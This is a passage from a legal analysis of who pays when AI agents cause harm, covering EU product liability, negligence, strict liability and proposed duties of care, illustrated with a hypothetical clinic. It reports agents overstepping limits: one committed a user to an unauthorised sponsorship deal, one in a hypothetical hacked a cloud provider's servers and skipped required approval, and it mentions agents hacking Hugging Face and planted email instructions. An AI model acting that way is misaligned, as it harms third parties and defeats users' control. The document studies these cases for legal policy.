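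England has moved the same way under its own data protection law. In *Farley v Paymaster*, a pension administrator posted statements about Sussex Police officers to out-of-date addresses. The High Court threw out all but 14 of more than 400 claims because the other officers could not show that anyone had opened their envelopes. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal revived those claims. It held that officers did not have to prove that a stranger had read their statements or meet a threshold of seriousness. Any fear of misuse, however, had to be objectively reasonable. A patient whose list went to an unknown address could therefore sue in England without proving that anyone had opened it.

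Awards for worry alone are likely to be small. In a 2024 case about Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for mere loss of control over data. That would barely cover a lawyer's letter for one patient, but paying it to all 40,000 of the clinic's patients would cost €4 million.

### The new Product Liability Directive

A patient might prefer to sue the developer, particularly if the clinic has little money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or online. It imposes strict liability, so the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to prove carelessness.

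Several of the rules suit claims about AI agents. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer is also responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. If an outsider exploits a defect, for example by planting an instruction in an email, the outsider's role does not reduce what the developer owes the victim.

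But the Directive allows claims only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If Joan's personal assistant wiped her family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them. The clinic could not claim for its corrupted appointment book, because the clinic is an organisation and uses the data professionally. If a defective agent changed Joan's allergy record and a doctor then prescribed a drug that made her ill, she could claim for the illness.

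The June email differs because the agent disclosed Joan's medication list without destroying or corrupting it, and embarrassment is not a medically recognised condition. One of the Directive's recitals states that privacy infringements should not by themselves trigger liability under it, though they may under other laws. Unless the leak made her ill, Joan would have to rely on the GDPR, and she would have a claim only against the clinic if the developer never handled her data.

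## Proposed duties of care specific to AI agents

Joan Pryce can win in negligence only by showing that a person or an organisation was careless, because an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong. That is difficult when nobody chose the step that harmed her. Some proposals from lawyers and legislators would define more exactly what care requires or make carelessness easier to prove, while others would make someone pay without proof of carelessness. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

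### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses an incident that the New York Times reported in March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and, without Heyneman's authorisation, committed him to a sponsorship deal costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

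Yao's remedy draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people truly act together only if their plans fit together, they respond to each other and each knows what the other intends. Agents can give the impression of doing this, so users trust them and stop checking. Under Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard, a system meets the standard of care if "its interface and architecture structurally enforce the planning norms" of real cooperation. In practice, the developer would have to provide four things:

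- **Constraint verification gates.** Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for confirmation. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- **Epistemic transparency.** When someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
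- **Runtime grounding.** During long or sensitive tasks, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by verifying a source or limiting the number of tool calls.
- **Forensic logging.** Whoever controls the recording keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If records are missing or selective, a court may infer that the design was defective, or make that party disprove fault.

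Users can often let an agent act without asking for approval. Under Yao's proposal, the developer would still have responsibility when they do. Waiving approval could count as the user's own carelessness, or as acceptance of the risk, if the waiver was informed, specific and proportionate to the danger. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing defamatory claims about someone. The developer would still need narrower permissions or a fresh check before the agent could send such claims.

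At the clinic, a gate would have caught the June email if it had shown a receptionist the address and the attachment. A grounding check that compared the address with Joan's record would have caught it even if no one was awake to review it. The standard would miss failings that involve no irreversible action, such as an agent reading ten years of notes to move an appointment or keeping an outdated remark about dizziness. Because the standard addresses developers, it would also do little about a clinic that bought a product with all four features, gave the agent the practice manager's account and approved every message without reading it.

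The treatment of waivers needs adapting too. The clinic waived approval for the confirmations its agent sent, but the risk fell on Joan, who had waived nothing. The clinic's waiver should affect only how the clinic and its supplier share the cost.

Yao would divide liability by using the log to classify the harmful step. If a chain of steps connects the harmful step to the goal a person set, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor who chose the methods. Liability then falls mainly on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. If the agent has substituted a new goal, Yao compares it to an employee who has abandoned the job. The user is then released from liability, and the developer is strictly liable. The June email belongs in the first group. A planted instruction to send out tomorrow's patient list would probably fall into the second, since nothing connects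 that step to answering patients. Releasing the user would be too generous to a clinic that had given its agent access to every record, unless the court treated the clinic as a deployer with duties of its own.

Yao sees it as an advantage that judges could check whether the four features exist without understanding machine learning. But this also makes it easy to comply on paper, for instance with a confirmation box that everyone clicks without reading. Yao concedes that users may get used to such gates and that the standard needs testing. An uninformative box would fail the standard, which requires that the user have a meaningful chance to review the action. That is a fair answer, but judges would then have to assess how well a gate works, which they could not do just by looking for it in the code.

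The standard should at least go out of date slowly, because it describes functions rather than products. For example, a spending cap or a preview could serve as a gate. Coding agents such as Claude Code already ask permission before some technically risky steps, and Yao wants developers to extend these requests to steps with legal consequences.

### Inferring human fault from an agent's design

The Operational Agency proposal from Mukherjee and Chang would help claimants prove a breach of the duty of care without changing the duty itself. They reject making AI systems legal persons, partly because critics warn that a machine with that status could take the blame but have no money to pay. They would instead have courts treat a system's observable traits as evidence about the people behind it. Its goals would indicate what those people intended, its ability to predict outcomes would indicate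 what they should have foreseen, and its safety features would indicate how much care they took. A diagram called the Operational Agency Graph would map how developers, deployers, users and agents each contributed to the harm.

Courts already infer a company's intentions from its policies, even when no single employee knew all the facts. Mukherjee and Chang think courts could use a system's programmed goal in the same way. If a developer told a system to maximise engagement "at all costs" and it foreseeably produced harmful content, that might suggest recklessness or negligence. They also argue that a developer should not be able to call a harm unforeseeable if its system's logs showed the risk, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it.

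If the clinic's agent had logged "recipient address does not match patient record" a second before it sent the June email, neither the clinic nor its supplier could convincingly argue that the mistake was unforeseeable. The software would have detected the mismatch and sent the email anyway because nobody had set it to stop.

The proposal is too vague about knowledge "embedded" in training data. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which contains warnings about almost everything, so almost any accident could count as foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits to the courts. The narrower rule about logged warnings avoids this problem, though a judge could probably treat such a warning as ordinary evidence without adopting the rest of the framework. The rule might also lead developers to remove risk checks so that they leave no record. The proposal partly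 addresses this, because a missing check would count against the developer as a weakness in its safety features.

### Recorded mandates

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. Under the paper's proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an independent registry would tie each agent to one or more identified people or organisations. A digital legal document attached to the agent would set out its mandate, and software would check the agent's acts against that mandate as they happen. Revoking the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch".

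The clinic's mandate might let its agent move bookings and send confirmations, without attachments, to patients' registered addresses. The software would have checked the June email against this mandate and refused to send it. Ordinary permissions could achieve much the same. The registry would be more useful when someone else's agent contacted the clinic. If an assistant asked to move Joan's appointment, the clinic could check that it was acting for her. If the assistant sent thousands of requests by mistake, the clinic would know whom to hold responsible. But a public registry would increase the risk of someone tracking Joan across services through her assistant's identity.

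Blycha and colleagues argue that existing law already supports such duties. In their view, published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a responsible director could not authorise one without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. The argument for limits and revocation is persuasive, but it does not show that a registry is needed, because a clinic could have both without one.

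A practice with six staff could not draft legal documents that software can enforce. Its supplier could reduce the cost by writing one mandate for hundreds of clinics, but the system would still depend on other organisations joining. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as a limitation and empirical validation as an open question. They justify the expense by arguing that courts work slowly and after the event, while agents act in seconds across many organisations.

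To keep rules from going out of date, each mandate could include a clause that applies the law in force at the time of the act. A legal change could then take effect without anyone rewriting every mandate. This would work well for a new retention period but less well for "appropriate" security, because someone would first have to decide what was appropriate for a given clinic.

### Dividing liability by what the deployer knew

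Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that agents need a new body of law. Herbosch asks which rules would give developers, deployers and victims the best incentives, and finds that most of the difficulties also arise with other complex products. Developers would be strictly liable in most cases, which would encourage them to improve their agents and warn customers about weaknesses. Deployers would remain liable in negligence, but those who knew more would be expected to take more care. For a simple tool with clear warnings, a deployer's liability could be close to strict. A person who had no choice about the agent could claim against both the developer and the deployer.

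Suppose the supplier had warned the clinic that the agent could confuse patients with the same surname unless every memory note carried a patient number. If the clinic ignored that warning, it should bear most of the loss from the June email. But if the supplier had said only that AI can make mistakes, the supplier should bear most of the loss.

Herbosch suggests reaching this result mostly by adjusting existing rules. American product liability is generally strict for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle, but liability for a design depends on whether the design was reasonable. Courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. They could also make logging part of the duty of care, so that a deployer without records would struggle to show it had been careful. A deployer could not defend itself just by showing that its agent made fewer mistakes than a person,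 because a better agent might have been reasonably available.

If a deployer's duty of care rises with its knowledge, a clinic that never opened the manual might seem to owe less care than one that read it. Herbosch partly avoids this problem by also considering the deployer's experience, the agent's complexity and where the deployer uses it. Negligence law addresses the rest by holding the clinic to what a reasonable clinic would have found out. It is harder to stop a supplier from hiding the one important warning among two hundred others. Courts would have to decide whether a clinic could realistically have understood the warning and acted on it, and they would not always agree.

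### Duties of loyalty

A human agent owes loyalty as well as care. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law, which Mukherjee and Chang quote, defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship", in which one person must put another's interests first. With an AI agent, that duty would have to fall on the company that provides the agent. In the 2010s, the legal scholar Jack Balkin made a similar argument about online services. He called companies that hold people's data "information fiduciaries" and said they should owe users confidentiality and loyalty, much as doctors and lawyers do.

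A duty of loyalty would cover conduct that a duty of care might miss. Suppose Joan's personal assistant steers her towards a private clinic that pays the assistant's provider a commission. The software has worked as the provider intended, and her data may be secure, but the provider has profited at her expense. A duty of loyalty would add little to her claim over the June email, because nobody gained from that mistake and her doctors already owe her confidentiality.

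In 2019 Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. Balkin replied that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That answers the objection about company law, but courts would still have to decide what loyalty requires in practice, such as whether an assistant could recommend its provider's own pharmacy if it disclosed the connection.

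Loyalty to the user can also be bad for everyone else, as an example from Singapore illustrates.

### Harm after everyone took care

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports the discussions of a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened. The group's more than 20 members came mostly from universities, law firms, government and business, and included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They considered a hypothetical case in which Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y.

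Alice gives the agent access to a document containing her card details, which a cloud company, Z, stores for her. She tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She later instructs it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack disrupts Z's business and exposes other customers' data, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent acknowledges that it would normally consult Alice, but notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up. A duty of loyalty to Alice would not have protected Z's other customers, since the agent harmed them while serving her interests.

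Those customers would have trouble at every stage of a negligence claim. They had no dealings with Company Y, and if Y owed them a duty of care, it might owe one to the whole world. Alice had told the agent to ask before sensitive steps, which the group listed among the measures a "reasonable non-technical user" might take. The group also listed monitoring the agent, which Alice could not do while asleep, but it left open how much monitoring the law should require of users. Y might have tested the agent thoroughly and provided approval features, and Z had followed industry standards on security. Y could argue that nobody would expect a booking assistant to start hacking. Some members answered that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so the risk was foreseeable. But negligence requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, and knowing that agents are unpredictable does not identify a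 type of harm.

The group met between March and May 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A judge would now be less likely to regard the agent's conduct as unimaginable, at least when considering what a developer should have anticipated. Even so, everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, in which case the customers would recover nothing in negligence. Data protection law, which IMDA left out of the discussion, might give them a claim against Z, but Z's security could well have been reasonable.

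Most members thought the existing common law could deal with many cases involving agents, though claimants would face serious problems of cost and proof. They disagreed about whether strict liability would be better.

### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, victims would not have to trace a fault through a model's training, the agent's design and the user's instructions. The IMDA group considered one version in which a designated company would pay the victim first and then recover shares from the others. Some members considered *Rylands v Fletcher* a useful precedent. In that nineteenth-century English case, a landowner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine when his reservoir burst, although he had not been negligent. Other members did not think a booking assistant was dangerous enough for that comparison.

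Opponents of strict liability feared that companies would avoid useful products if they faced unlimited claims, and that users would become careless if someone else always paid. They also argued that strict liability treats a company that invested in safeguards the same as one that did not.

The clinic's earlier figures suggest that this last objection is mostly wrong. Human approval costs the clinic €60,000 a year and reduces the expected harm to patients from €120,000 to €30,000. Under strict liability, the clinic would expect to pay €90,000 with approval and €120,000 without it, so it would still have a reason to be careful. Strict liability would also make the clinic pay for the remaining €30,000 of harm, which negligence leaves with the patients if the clinic was careful.

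This can affect whether the clinic should use an agent at all. Herbosch points out that negligence liability may not discourage people from doing too much of a risky activity. Suppose the agent saves the clinic €80,000 a year in wages and approval costs €60,000. The clinic is €20,000 better off, so it keeps the agent. But the agent also causes €30,000 of harm to patients, which brings its total cost to €90,000, more than it saves. Strict liability would make the clinic pay for that harm too, and it would probably go back to an online form.

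The same reasoning can count against strict liability. If shorter phone queues were worth another €20,000 to patients, and the clinic could not charge for them, the agent would produce €100,000 of benefits at a cost of €90,000. Strict liability would still lead the clinic to abandon it. Herbosch therefore suggests using insurance schemes or public subsidies to spread some of the cost across society when an agent's benefits go to people other than its developer and deployer.

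Small deployers would need insurance in any case. A one-in-200 yearly chance of a €6 million leak amounts to an expected loss of €30,000 a year, but the leak itself would bankrupt the clinic and leave most patients without compensation. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless organisations had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. Yao prefers to keep liability mainly based on fault, but accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or compensation funds may work better when evidence is unavailable or the responsible party cannot pay.

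The IMDA group also discussed compromises. Legislators could limit strict liability to high-risk uses or to products sold to consumers, cap the damages, or exclude victims too many steps removed from the agent. They could also keep negligence but presume fault until the company disproves it. That would suit the clinic's mistake, because the clinic and its supplier hold logs and settings that Joan cannot see. EU data protection law already takes a similar approach to security. But a presumption would not help Z's other customers if Company Y could prove that it had been careful. Those customers would bear the loss themselves unless there were some form of liability without fault or a compensation fund.

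### Proposals in the United States

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This liability would suit a case like Alice's, in which the agent harmed strangers while doing something nobody wanted. The draft had one Republican backer as of 4 December, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

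The word "unintended" could cause disputes. If an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, the developer might argue that the attacker intended the result. A detailed list of covered failures would be clearer, but developers would probably encounter a new kind of failure before Congress could update the list. The clause would also put responsibility on developers, so it would not by itself define how much care the clinic should take.

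Other drafts would apply to deployers. On 18 March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* says the bill would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. That duty might add little in Pennsylvania, where organisations already have a duty to protect the data they collect, but could matter more in Georgia, whose highest court found no such general duty.

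The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create federal product liability rules for AI. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system for personal or commercial use, which would include the clinic. According to the bill's findings, reproduced on Congress.wiki, unpredictable liability particularly threatens small businesses. A uniform rule could reduce that uncertainty, though the clinic would still need advice on what the rule required.

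The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted model bills for US states. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would make developers of the most advanced models pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or a defect. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) adds that victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury, and that developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to others. Existing negligence claims would remain available, and Joan would need one because the leak of a single medication list is not catastrophic harm.

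The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) would treat advanced models as products and allow joint and several liability along the value chain, which generally means that a victim can recover the full loss from any responsible party. If the chain included deployers, an insured clinic might have to pay first for a defect in its supplier's model. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends joint and several liability, and suggests that Congress consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities to shift responsibility. That limit would help small clinics because they can seldom negotiate their suppliers' standard terms.

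The institute also recommends that the law impute liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a rule could make the clinic as liable for the agent's mistakes as it would be for a human receptionist's. The clinic would then have to compensate Joan for a mistake that would be careless in a person, even if it had chosen, configured and supervised the agent well.
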